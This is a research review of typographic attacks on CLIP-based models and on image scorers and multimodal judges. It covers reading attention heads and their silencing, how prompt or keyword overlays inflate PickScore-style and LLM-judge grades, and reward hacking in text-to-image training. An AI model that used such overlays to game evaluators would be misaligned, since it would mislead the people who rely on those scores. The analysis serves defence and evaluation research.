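Most attention heads did not respond especially strongly to the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word became easy to recover only after the layers that contained these heads.

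The researchers then silenced heads one at a time, starting with the head with the highest text share, by setting each head's contribution to the summary token to zero. They kept a head silenced if this improved accuracy on attacked pictures. The search stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or when too many heads in a row had failed to help. *Dyslexify* requires no retraining, so it can also be used to repair the model.

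| Encoder | Heads silenced | Attacked pictures | Attacked pictures with text blurred, no heads silenced | Ordinary pictures | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
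| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the model has to pick the word shown in an image from a list. Silencing the heads lowered every model's score on this test by 12 to 31 points but hardly changed its recognition of ordinary objects.

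The column for blurred text shows how much accuracy a more direct repair restores: a text detector finds the words and a program blurs them before the unmodified model classifies the image. Silencing the heads achieved 67% to 92% of the improvement from blurring. Blurring is therefore the stronger defence on these pictures, although it requires a text detector for every image.

The selection procedure favours heads that help on the pictures used for the search, so success on other pictures is better evidence. On three sets of photographs with words on sticky notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points.

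A second experiment tested causation more directly than silencing the selected heads. The researchers changed how much attention the summary token paid to itself, which determines how much is left for the patches. Typographic attacks became less effective when the patches received less attention and more effective when they received more. This shows that the heads help cause the errors, rather than merely being active when they occur.

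It doesn't show that they are the only route. After the silencing, the models still identified between 25% and 54% of the words in the reading test. The patch tokens also keep whatever information they had about the text, and Hufe and colleagues warn that models such as LLaVA use those tokens directly. Their experiments measure labels, so they don't show how far the cosine similarity with the written word would fall.

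In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object that attention weights show which parts of an image a head attends to but not what information it takes from them. They broke down each head's output into recurring features and examined the pictures that activated each one. Some features responded to pictures of the same thing, such as mallards, while others responded to pictures that had little in common except lettering. The lettering features were concentrated in particular heads.

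When the researchers stopped those heads from attending to the patches in five LAION-2B encoders, average accuracy on RTA-100, a set of sticky-note attacks, rose from 55.1% to 70.8%. *Dyslexify* reached 66.1% in the same comparison. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.4 points. A different way of choosing heads therefore supports the same explanation, though again only for OpenCLIP models.

In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended the test to larger vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. These models rely on the patch tokens, so they silenced the text heads for every token instead of only the summary token. They report that this substantially improved the models' answers about pictures containing misleading text.

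### Do the two explanations fit together?

Repeated captions explain why CLIP learned to read, and specialised attention heads explain how it reads. Neither finding proves the other, because CLIP could have learned to read from repeated captions even if every head were involved, and the specialised heads could have developed for some other reason.

The behaviour of individual heads does fit the training data, though. Nearly half of LAION's pictures contain no detected text, so it would be useful for a reading head to contribute little when there is no text. In ViT-B, the head with the highest text share worked roughly this way, attending more to the image patches when the researchers had added a word. Some pictures without an added word also drew high attention, but these contained watermarks or copyright tags.

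Hufe and colleagues also looked for a link between training data and the ability to read text in two medical models, one trained on X-rays and the other on pictures of skin lesions. X-rays often carry a printed letter such as "R", while skin-lesion pictures usually have no such marks. According to the paper's text, written words were easier to recover from the X-ray model, as the training-data explanation predicts, but the figure's heading gives the opposite result. Even without that contradiction, a comparison of two models trained on such different pictures would be weak evidence.

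A better test would be to search for reading heads in a CLIP model trained without pictures that contain text. If captions that repeat the text in their pictures produce these heads, that model should have fewer of them, or its heads should be less selective for text. Lin, He and colleagues have released a suitable model, but none of these studies reports such a search.

Differences between existing models are harder to explain. Lin, He and colleagues wrote single words on plain backgrounds and measured the cosine similarity between each picture and its word. It averaged 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, and they concluded that OpenCLIP was more biased towards text. But *SCAM* found that written words misled OpenAI's encoders more often than those trained on LAION-2B. On ImageNet-Atr, accuracy was similar, at 31.7% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 29.4% for LAION's.

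Part of the disagreement may come from comparing raw cosines between models, since one model may give higher cosines to everything. Reading a word on a blank background is also a different task from choosing between a word and an object, and a model could read well and still give the object more weight. Repeated captions explain why a model would learn to read, but they don't by themselves explain how much influence the word has when the picture shows something else.

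### Does filtering remove the ability to read?

The model trained on Apple's filtered data lost only two points on ImageNet-Atr, and some of that loss may have come from letters covering part of the object. But a classification test can't distinguish a model that can't read from one that reads the word and still chooses the object. Cao and colleagues expected their model to read less well and recommended a separate text reader, but they didn't measure how well their model could still read.

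Lin, He and colleagues removed every LAION picture with detected text, applied further quality filters and trained a model on the remaining 107 million pairs. Its average cosine similarity for words on plain backgrounds was 0.163, about half the value for OpenAI's CLIP. The text detector had missed some words, so some training captions still repeated text in their pictures.

A cosine of 0.163 doesn't prove that the model can still read, because a picture and an unrelated caption can also have a cosine above zero. A better test would compare each picture's cosine with its own word to its cosines with other words. If the correct word scored no higher than the others, the model would have lost the ability to read. The scores varied more than those of OpenAI's CLIP, with a standard deviation of 0.065 compared with 0.030, which might mean that the model recognised some words and not others.

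Their experiments with BLIP, the kind of model ImageReward is built on, suggest that the ability is weaker, not absent. They trained BLIP on 3 million LAION image-text pairs and then on specific tasks, some of which required reading.

| Pictures in the first stage of training | Questions about text in photographs | Finding photographs whose captions mention their text | General questions about photographs |
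|---|---|---|---|
| Only pictures with text | 19.1% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Random selection | 15.4% | 56.3% | 71.1% |
| Only pictures without text | 13.7% | 31.8% | 71.2% |

Removing pictures with text from the first stage of training made BLIP much worse at finding the right photograph, but had a smaller effect on its answers to questions about text. Some of its remaining ability to answer those questions could have come from the second stage, which included pictures with text, and some may have been possible to answer without reading the text. Performance on general questions hardly changed.

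## Do scorers trained on human preferences inherit the weakness?

Scorers trained on human preferences probably inherit some of CLIP's response to written words, but searches of research preprints found no study that measured this. The inference is based on the encoders these scorers use and the human choices they are trained on. People's dislike of stray lettering could weaken the effect.

### The argument for inheritance

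*ReNO* (2024), a method for improving generated images, lists the same CLIP ViT-H/14 model as the basis of both PickScore and HPSv2. Their developers trained it further on human choices, but it started with whatever ability to read it had learned from web captions. The LAION aesthetic predictor applies a linear formula with weights w to the image vector from a fixed CLIP encoder, so lettering that moves the vector by d changes the rating by exactly w·d. Even with no prompt to match, a word could raise the rating by moving the vector towards those of pictures that raters liked.

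Shared encoders also make agreement between scorers less informative. *ReNO* combines four scores, and three of them (HPSv2, PickScore and its version of CLIPScore) use ViT-H/14. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) compares six scorers, four of which depend on CLIP. If a word written in an image inflates one of these scores, it may well inflate the others, in which case averaging won't remove the error.

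The argument also assumes that preference data rarely include images containing the word for something they don't show. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how two of the datasets were collected. For HPSv2, annotators compared images that different generators had made from the same prompt. For PickScore, users wrote their own prompts and chose between two images or declared a tie. Neither procedure deliberately added misleading words, so such images appear only if a generator happens to produce them. That makes the assumption plausible, but it still needs to be checked by running a text detector over the Pick-a-Pic images and counting how often a word from the prompt appears without the thing it names.

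A simplified scorer shows why the missing examples matter:

r = a × s + b × t

Here s is how well the picture shows the prompt, t is how well its writing matches the prompt, and a and b are weights that training can change. For a pair in which someone chose image 1, training reduces the loss L = −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice. The loss depends on b as follows:

∂L/∂b = −(1 − P) × (t₁ − t₂)

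If neither picture contains a matching word, t₁ − t₂ is zero and the pair doesn't change b. Matching words will appear more often when the prompt requests text, such as a shop sign. People presumably prefer the sign with the right words, so t₁ is larger than t₂ and training increases b. Training would reduce b only if the data had many pairs in which the rejected picture had the better-matching words. Real scorers are more complicated than a sum of two terms, and training their other weights could change their response to text by accident. The formula therefore shows that preference data provide little correction, but it doesn't rule one out.

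Preference training has not repaired some of CLIP's other weaknesses. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each scorer one image and two descriptions, and counted how often the correct description scored higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The average below covers tests of how objects and attributes fit together, where objects are, and how many there are. One of these tests, Winoground, uses captions that arrange the same things differently.

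| Scorer | Predicting human choices | Visual understanding, average | Winoground | Counting test from CVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| VQAScore | 56.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 63.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 77.2% | 75.9% | 59.5% |
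| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 66.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before preference training | 56.6% | 89.4% | 83.4% | 70.5% |

PickScore and HPSv2 predicted people's choices better than CLIP but had lower averages for visual understanding. The CLIP model in the table may not be the exact one they started from, so the differences don't reliably measure the effect of preference training. They are consistent with Su and colleagues' explanation that two images for the same prompt often differ in style as well as accuracy, so a scorer can predict many choices from style alone.

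None of these tests uses an image whose text contradicts the picture. The counting results are still relevant to the turtle example, because a scorer that can barely count gets little evidence from the picture to counter the written word "six". They don't show whether the word then determines the score.

### Do voters teach scorers to dislike stray text?

People may reject pictures with stray or garbled words, and a scorer trained on their choices could learn to do the same. In *TIQA*, Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) collected at least 50 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each of 10,000 pieces of text cut from generated images. They report that people heavily penalise malformed letters, broken strokes and irregular spacing.

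Those raters judged how the letters looked and were instructed to ignore meaning and spelling as far as possible. The prompts also included requests for text, so a neatly printed keyword that nobody asked for is a different case. People might dislike it, ignore it or mistake it for a caption.

Even a strong dislike of lettering needn't teach a scorer to ignore what the words mean. Su and colleagues split a score into two parts, which helps to explain why:

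r(x, c) = r̄(x) + r̃(x, c)

The score of image x for prompt c can be split into r̄(x), the image's average score across many prompts, and r̃(x, c), the remainder that depends on c. A scorer can fit votes against ugly lettering by lowering r̄(x), while a matching word still raises r̃(x, c). Suppose an overlay lowers r̄(x) by 0.4 and its match with the prompt adds 1.0. The total rises by 0.6, which gives the edited picture a 65% chance of being preferred to the unedited one. If the overlay lowers r̄(x) by 1.5 instead, the total falls by 0.5 and the chance drops to 38%. In that second case, comparing only the edited and unedited pictures would suggest that the scorer resists text, even though a matching word still scores 1.0 higher than an unrelated word that looks just as bad.

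Scorers also don't reliably learn to penalise faults that people notice easily. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair shared a prompt, but only one had visible faults, such as duplicated limbs or distorted tennis rackets. A scorer got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

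| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

HPSv2's result on 202 pairs is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. ImageReward did better, so preference training can teach a scorer to penalize visible faults to some extent. UnifiedReward was usually correct when its scores differed, but it tied on almost half the pairs.

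These faults don't involve lettering, and a scorer could detect bad letters more easily than an extra arm. The LAION predictor differs because part of its training data was collected to improve its ratings of lettering. That data might make it penalise garbled words but also reward an attractive caption. Koltsov and colleagues note that preference scores in general weren't designed to isolate faults in text.

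### What direct tests would have to show

The searches found no study that added keyword or prompt overlays to images and reported the change in PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, HPSv3, UnifiedReward or VQAScore, though one may exist. The published classification results for CLIP can't substitute for such a study, because they measure changes in predicted labels rather than in these scores, and preference training may have altered how the encoder responds to text in images.

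The closest evidence from actual generators concerns CLIPScore. *Type-R* (2024) presents a method for correcting misspelled words in generated images. TextDiffuser, a generator built to render text, got higher CLIP scores than Type-R, although a GPT model's evaluation favoured Type-R. *Type-R* suggests that CLIP may reward TextDiffuser's plain pictures of words because it gives words more weight than objects. But both systems are supposed to produce text, so some of TextDiffuser's higher score may be justified.

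Work on reward hacking has often focused on features other than embedded text. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), for example, warns that a generator could exploit a scorer's response to brightness, contrast, saturation or style, but does not list text.

Even a small text effect on PickScore could matter. If PickScore's scale factor is about 100, as in the earlier CLIP example, an overlay that raises the cosine by 0.01 adds one point to the score. That would raise a tied picture's chance of being preferred from 50% to 73%.

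VQAScore isn't trained on human preferences, so voters' dislike of stray text can't have affected it. The version from Lin and colleagues still relies on a CLIP image encoder, and its question can be read literally. VQAScore did much better than CLIP in the tests by Su and colleagues, so it may have stronger visual evidence against a false caption. But a model that recognises objects well can still count a written phrase as something the figure shows, so only an overlay test can measure the effect.

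### What changes with a multimodal language model?

A CLIP-based scorer such as PickScore compresses the whole picture into a vector before comparing it with the prompt. HPSv3's backbone can process the prompt together with different parts of the picture, so it has a better chance of representing "the word six" and "eight turtles" as separate facts. But it may also read small print and long sentences that CLIP would miss, which could make a prompt overlay more effective at misleading it.

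HPSv3 has a new backbone, but it is still trained to give scores that predict which of two pictures people chose for the same prompt. If few pairs include a picture that contains the prompt's word as text but lacks the object, training does little to make the scorer distinguish the word from the object, even if its backbone represents the difference.

Su and colleagues found that HPSv3 was 10.2 percentage points better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B at predicting human choices but 12.9 points worse at visual understanding. They attribute the loss to preference training. But HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, according to the paper that introduced it, so some of the gap may come from comparing it with a newer model. The two also produce scores differently. Qwen2.5-VL's score is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the image is a good picture of the prompt.

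The controlled experiments are more convincing. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B, a smaller model, on ImageReward's preference data, and its average visual-understanding score fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. SmolVLM2, which has a different language backbone, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. When they added pairs with one image and two descriptions to the training data, Qwen3-2B averaged 85.3% and predicted human choices just as well as before. The data therefore caused much of the loss, and a better backbone didn't prevent it.

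The added pairs covered attributes, positions and counts. None was designed to test whether a scorer relies on embedded text. A pair designed for that would use the picture of eight turtles with "six" written on it and reward the scorer for preferring the description "eight turtles" to "six turtles".

Ban and colleagues provide separate evidence that HPSv3 scores can rise while images follow their prompts less closely. They trained an image generator using HPSv3 as the only reward, and its score on yes/no questions about whether its images matched the prompts fell by roughly 14%. The result doesn't show whether text in the images contributed to the drop.

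Newer preference data could change the argument, because recent generators spell better and their pictures contain more readable words. Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between generated images, has trained a preference scorer on about 5 million votes from April 2025 to June 2026. According to *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), these votes cover more than 100 generators, and the scorer uses Qwen3.6-27B with a linear formula on top. The scorer could have learned to discount readable words that the prompt didn't request if voters often rejected images containing them, or to respond more strongly to matching text if most of the readable words were requested.

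UnifiedReward also uses a multimodal language model, but it outputs a whole-number rating. Its many ties in the test by Hong and colleagues show how coarse these ratings are. A text overlay might leave most ratings unchanged and raise a few by a full point, so a test would need many images to detect a modest effect.

### How much do scores move without any text?

Some scores change even when people can't see any difference between two images. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, generated images for 1,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3. They added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255, scored the images again and recorded how much each score changed, ignoring direction. They also tested DSGScore, which scores an image using a set of yes/no questions about it.

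| Scorer | Average change, in points | Largest change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 |
| DSGScore | 3.09 | 50.00 |

The CLIPScores in this study average about 26, which is consistent with multiplying the raw cosine by 100. If the cosine is multiplied by 2.5 instead, the average change is about 0.02 and the largest is about 0.18. For VQAScore, the probability of "Yes" changes by less than half a percentage point on average, but the largest change is more than 10 points. DSGScore can jump because one flipped answer may change a large share of the total.

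These figures give a baseline for any test of written text. An overlay that raises one picture's CLIPScore by 0.5 on the study's scale has a smaller effect than the average invisible edit. That rise is also close to the 0.63 gap between the average scores of Stable Diffusion 3 and the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 in one of the study's runs.

Averaging over many pictures can reveal smaller effects if random changes raise the score about as often as they lower it. If the changes also follow a bell curve, their average size of 0.74 means the random error in the mean change across 1,000 pictures is only about 0.03. An overlay that consistently added 0.5 would then stand out.

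Lin, He and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed repeated words from LAION pictures. The difference was 0.035, or 3.5 points on this scale, almost five times the average change from the invisible edit. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different CLIP encoders.

### Watermarks

A visible watermark may contain an agency's name or a logo, so it can influence a scorer through its words, its appearance and any associations the scorer has learned for it. An invisible watermark hides a signal in the pixels and contains no words for people to read.

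Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, measured six invisible watermarks that generators add while making an image. They used 5,000 images from ordinary photo captions and compared marked and unmarked images from the same generator. CLIP-IQA is a CLIP-based measure of technical quality that doesn't use the prompt. Each entry is the average change in score, calculated as:

relative change = 100% × average(marked score − unmarked score) / (highest unmarked score − lowest unmarked score)

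| Watermark | CLIP-IQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | −4.24% | −0.45% | +0.30% | +0.58% |
| Gaussian Shading | −0.10% | +0.05% | −0.20% | −0.12% |
| RingID | −0.20% | −0.16% | −0.02% | −0.06% |
| MaXsive | +0.25% | −0.52% | −0.09% | +0.12% |
| METR | −0.39% | −1.44% | −2.49% | −0.46% |
| TreeRing | +0.89% | +0.24% | +0.38% | +0.73% |

Most of the changes are small, and their direction varies. Dividing by the full range makes them look smaller than dividing by the standard deviation would, because one unusually good and one unusually bad image can set the range. If the scores followed a bell curve, the range across 5,000 images would be about seven standard deviations. METR's effect on ImageReward would then be a little under 0.2 standard deviations, and Stable Signature's effect on CLIP-IQA about 0.3. A fall of 0.3 standard deviations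 is modest but could still affect a close ranking.

The changes may also reflect differences between the pictures. Most built-in methods alter the generator's starting noise, which can change the content, while Stable Signature retrains part of the generator. The figures therefore help check whether watermarking lowers image quality, but they don't isolate a scorer's response to the hidden signal.

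In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of web images for visible logos and text that would mislead CLIP-like models and LLaVA. They excluded text that exactly matched a class name, placed each remaining item on pictures from other classes, and measured how often the model switched to the target class. They kept the most effective items and then looked for the best position, which was usually near the top of the picture.

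Marks could succeed without naming the target correctly. "Senors" worked for "senior", and brown logos worked for "brown hair". Some marks still worked when small or partly transparent, and combinations of text and graphics succeeded up to 100% of the time. An agency's mark could therefore affect a model even if the agency's name has nothing to do with the prompt.

These rates come from marks chosen because they worked, so an ordinary stock-photo watermark would probably do less. They also measure how often the label changed, so they don't show whether such a mark would raise or lower an aesthetic or preference score.

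## Do multimodal judges give higher scores when the prompt is written on the image?

Most multimodal judges tested so far give higher scores when the prompt is written on the image. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues wrote the generation prompt on images, and the average grade rose for all eight judges and all five kinds of picture they tested. For two of the judges, though, a plain black border raised grades about as much, so the words may explain little of the rise in those judges' grades.

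Either result was plausible, as with HPSv3. A judge that can tell the objects from the writing could discount the word "six", but one that reads text better than CLIP could be misled more by it unless it also checks the picture.

GPT-4o's accuracy in *SCAM* fell by only about five points when words were digitally added to the images, which suggests that multimodal judges might not be misled by a written prompt. But that test only offered the model two names for one object. A judge grading an image has to consider number, colour, background and action together, and if it is unsure about some of them, it could rely on the writing instead.

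### What FRAME measured

FRAME, Hwang and colleagues' benchmark, contains 100 images in each of five domains: people, animals, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. For each image, the researchers combined details from a list, such as a theatre, three black pianos and a side view for an indoor scene. GPT-4o turned the details into a sentence and DALL-E 3 generated the picture, often from the deliberately altered version of the prompt described earlier. Many images therefore differ from their original prompt in known ways, and adding a caption doesn't correct those mismatches.

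Human annotators graded how well each unedited image matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. The multimodal judges had to give a number from 0 to 5 for "quality, coherence, and relevance", without an explanation. Their grades therefore reflect more than prompt-matching, and the two scales can't be compared directly. GPT-4o gave the images an average of 1.28, while the human average was 2.57.

The researchers then edited the images and asked the judges again. Some edits wrote text on the image, either a keyword, the label "Reference Image" or the whole prompt. Others added no text: higher or lower brightness, gamma correction (which changes the midtones), black borders, boxes drawn around objects and, for people, a beauty filter. The outdoor prompts name no objects, so that domain has no keywords or boxes.

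In the main results for five judges, the prompt overlay raised the average score in all 25 combinations of judge and domain, by 3.0% to 109.6%. The average also rose in all 15 combinations for the three additional judges in the appendix.

Percentages exaggerate the effect on judges whose scores start close to zero. LLaVA-1.5-13B's average score for the animal pictures rose from 0.83 to 1.74 with the prompt overlay, an increase of 109.6%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average on the same pictures rose by more points, from 3.17 to 4.56, but by only 43.9%. The table below therefore gives the changes in points, averaged over the five domains from the published figures.

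| Judge | Unedited grade | "Reference Image" | Black border | Prompt overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.13 | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.64 |
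| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | +0.13 | +0.04 | +0.82 |

On a five-point scale, a rise of 0.82 could move a mediocre image ahead of a good one. A rise of 0.10 would matter mainly between images whose scores were already close. The averages don't show which images gained most. The overlay can change the rankings if it raises bad matches more than good ones, but not if it raises every image equally. FRAME includes a human grade for each image, so anyone with the individual judge grades could check whether bad matches gained more.

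### How much of the rise comes from the words?

Black borders add no information about the prompt, yet they raised the average in 23 of the 25 combinations in the main results. Comparing the two edits separates the judges:

| Judge and domain | Prompt overlay | Black border |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, people | +7.0% | +7.3% |
| GPT-4o, indoor scenes | +44.1% | +13.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, animals | +109.6% | +14.5% |

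The prompt overlay raised grades more than the border did in every domain for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and all three LLaVA models. The words, or at least the presence of writing, affect those six judges' grades. The overlay had the larger effect in three of the five domains for GPT-4.1, and only in the outdoor domain for GPT-4.1-mini.

The "Reference Image" label is a better control than the border because it is also text. The prompt overlay raised the grade more than the label did in 39 of the 40 combinations. The exception was GPT-4.1 on animals, where the two had almost equal effects. This suggests that the content of the text matters, perhaps slightly even for GPT-4.1. But the prompt is longer than the label and was printed in smaller type, so the amount of text could also explain the difference. Ruling that out would have required a control with an unrelated sentence of the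 same length.

The keyword and the label are closer in length, and the researchers printed both in the same type size. The keyword produced the higher grade in 27 of 32 combinations. Its advantage was usually small, averaging 0.09 points for GPT-4o and 0.17 for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the label raised grades slightly more than the keyword did. The words "Reference Image" may raise that judge's grades because they suggest quality, or any lettering may have the same effect. The whole prompt still raised grades by over half a point more than the label did.

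At least one judge, GPT-4o, responded more to boxes around the objects than to the written prompt. For indoor scenes, boxes raised its average score from 1.14 to 2.05, while the prompt overlay raised it to 1.64. Boxes also had the larger effect for people and animals. Some of the rise from boxes could be deserved, since a box may help a judge find an object it had overlooked. A written prompt repeats a request the judge already has, so it doesn't justify a higher score in the same way.

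### Why a high success rate proves little

Hwang and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of combinations of domain and edit in which the average grade went up. It was 64.71% for GPT-4o-mini and 67.65% for GPT-4o. Any rise counts as a success, however small, so edits that changed grades only at random would still succeed about half the time.

The beauty filter is a useful example because the researchers tried only one version of it. It raised the average score for four judges and lowered it for the other four.

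For most of the other edits, they tried several versions and reported the most effective one for each judge and domain. There were five positions for text, seven widths for borders and 16 settings for brightness and gamma. This makes a rise more likely even when the edit has no real effect. If each version had an independent 50% chance of raising the average, the chance that at least one of k versions would do so is:

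P(at least one rise) = 1 − 0.5ᵏ

That gives 97% for five positions and 99% for seven borders. The real chances must be lower, because a border 15 pixels wide will affect a judge in much the same way as a 20-pixel one. They would still be above 50%, so a success rate of 65% is not by itself evidence of a weakness.

Choosing the best version also makes the rises look larger. Suppose an edit has no real effect but changes each image's grade at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average change over 100 images then has a standard error of 0.05. On average, the best of five independent positions would show a rise of about 0.06 points, and the best of seven borders about 0.07. With these invented but plausible numbers, selection could produce most of GPT-4.1's rises of 0.10 and 0.08, but only a small part of LLaVA-1.5-13B's rise of 0.82.

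Every edit in a row is measured against the same unedited average, so if that average happened to be low, every edit would seem to raise the grades. GPT-4.1's grades for animals rose after all seven edits, including changes in brightness. Comparing the prompt with the "Reference Image" label avoids this problem, and each was tried in five positions to find a good one, so the 39 out of 40 from that comparison is more convincing than the 40 out of 40 against the unedited images.

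### Does a blank panel have the same effect?

FRAME lacks a blank-box control, but *Cure or Poison?* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2025) used one for a simpler task. It tested three vision-language models on 1,000 questions of the form "Is there a backpack in the image?" One condition added an empty white strip below the picture, without covering any of it. Another printed the question on the strip and also asked it in the usual way.

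| Model | Accuracy: original image | Blank strip | Question on the strip | "Yes" answers: original → question on the strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.2% | 80.5% | 83.0% | 32% → 38% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 74.4% | 75.0% | 63.2% | 53% → 68% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.0% | 84.0% | 64.0% | 62% → 82% |

The blank strip had little effect, so the large changes came from the writing. For LLaVA-1.5, the extra "yes" answers were almost all wrong. If the object was present in half the questions, which fits the published figures, the model said "yes" to about 28% of the questions about missing objects with the original image and about 68% with the question printed below the picture.

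A scorer that adds up answers to yes/no questions would count each of those mistakes as evidence that the image matches the prompt. But the test doesn't show whether the object's name caused the mistakes, because every printed question contained it. A model that answers "yes" more often whenever it sees any writing would give the same result. Repeating the test with a printed question about a different object would separate these two possible causes.

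Printed words made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more accurate. On the same assumption, most of its additional "yes" answers were correct, because it had been answering "no" about objects that were present, but its wrong "yes" answers also increased, from roughly 2% to 5% of the questions about absent objects.

Wang and colleagues attribute LLaVA's collapse to its CLIP encoder. In the encoder's last layer, the patches containing the question had much higher attention weights than the rest of the image, while Qwen's encoder gave similar features with and without the writing. Attention weights alone don't prove the cause, but the explanation fits both the earlier evidence about CLIP's reading heads and the results from FRAME, where LLaVA-1.5-13B had the largest rise and Qwen2.5-VL-32B one of the smaller ones. Still, Qwen's scores rose by 0.21 points with the prompt overlay and by only 0.05 with a border, so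 writing on an image can raise a judge's scores even when the encoder's features stay similar.

### What happens when a judge compares two images?

A judge might focus more on the contents of pictures when it has to choose between two. Hwang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini. For each original image, they generated a second one with the same settings, asked the model which was better, then edited the original and asked again.

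In four of the five domains, the originals won no more often than their rivals before the edits but more often afterward. The ranking of the two sets of images reversed although the pictures showed the same things as before. The reversal needn't reflect a large effect, because a few changed choices are enough when two sets start nearly level.

It also isn't certain that writing caused the effect. The caption of the figure with these results and the paper's appendix both describe the edit as the prompt overlay. According to a footnote, however, each domain received whichever edit had produced the highest average grade in the main experiment. For GPT-4.1-mini, people, animals and indoor scenes would then have received black borders, illustrations a keyword, and only outdoor scenes the prompt overlay. The experiment shows that edits can sway a choice between images, but it is weak evidence about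 text until the discrepancy is resolved.

Hwang and colleagues also tested pairs of edits, and the best pair included the prompt overlay in four of the five domains. The best pair beat the best single edit by only 0.01 to 0.08 points, and trying every pair makes it more likely that one comes out ahead by chance.

### Do warnings or step-by-step reasoning help?

The same study tried two changes to the judge's instructions. One told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard "superficial or stylistic perturbations" that didn't affect how well the image matched the prompt. The other told it to explain its reasoning step by step before grading. The figures below are averages over four domains and exclude outdoor scenes.

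| Instructions to GPT-4.1-mini | Unedited grade | Prompt overlay | Black border | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 | +5.8% | +10.4% | −1.0% |
| With a warning | 1.27 | +5.3% | +10.1% | +1.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.72 | +6.0% | +7.4% | +4.1% |

Neither change meaningfully altered the effect of the prompt overlay. Reasoning somewhat reduced the effect of borders but increased the effect of boxes, perhaps because the boxes directed the judge's attention to particular objects while it reasoned.

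The warning didn't mention writing, and a judge could reasonably treat a sentence in the picture as content rather than style. A more specific instruction might work better, although a warning that named typographic attacks had already failed in *SCAM*. GPT-4.1-mini was also an unhelpful choice for this experiment, because borders had affected it more than words had. The result doesn't show whether a warning would help GPT-4o or the LLaVA models, where the words had a much clearer effect.

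The researchers chose the overlay positions using the standard instructions, then kept them for the other two sets of instructions. Unlike the main results, the rises of 5.3% and 6.0% therefore didn't benefit from a new search for the best position. They suggest that GPT-4.1-mini's small response to the overlay was not just due to a lucky choice, though the same argument applies to its larger response to borders.

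### Are newer judges more stable?

The judges in FRAME date from 2025 or earlier. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models, including several from late 2025, on a related task. Each judge received an image, a question about it and a written answer, and graded the answer from 1 to 10. The judge then graded the answer again with either the question or a keyword written on the image. This test used 193 examples.

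They measured stability by comparing the original grade, y, with the new one, ŷ:

stability = average of [1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)]

The denominator is the largest possible change from the original grade. A grade of 7 could fall by six points or rise by three, so a change of one point gives 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means no grade changed. The formula uses the absolute difference, so a rise from 7 to 8 counts the same as a fall from 7 to 6.

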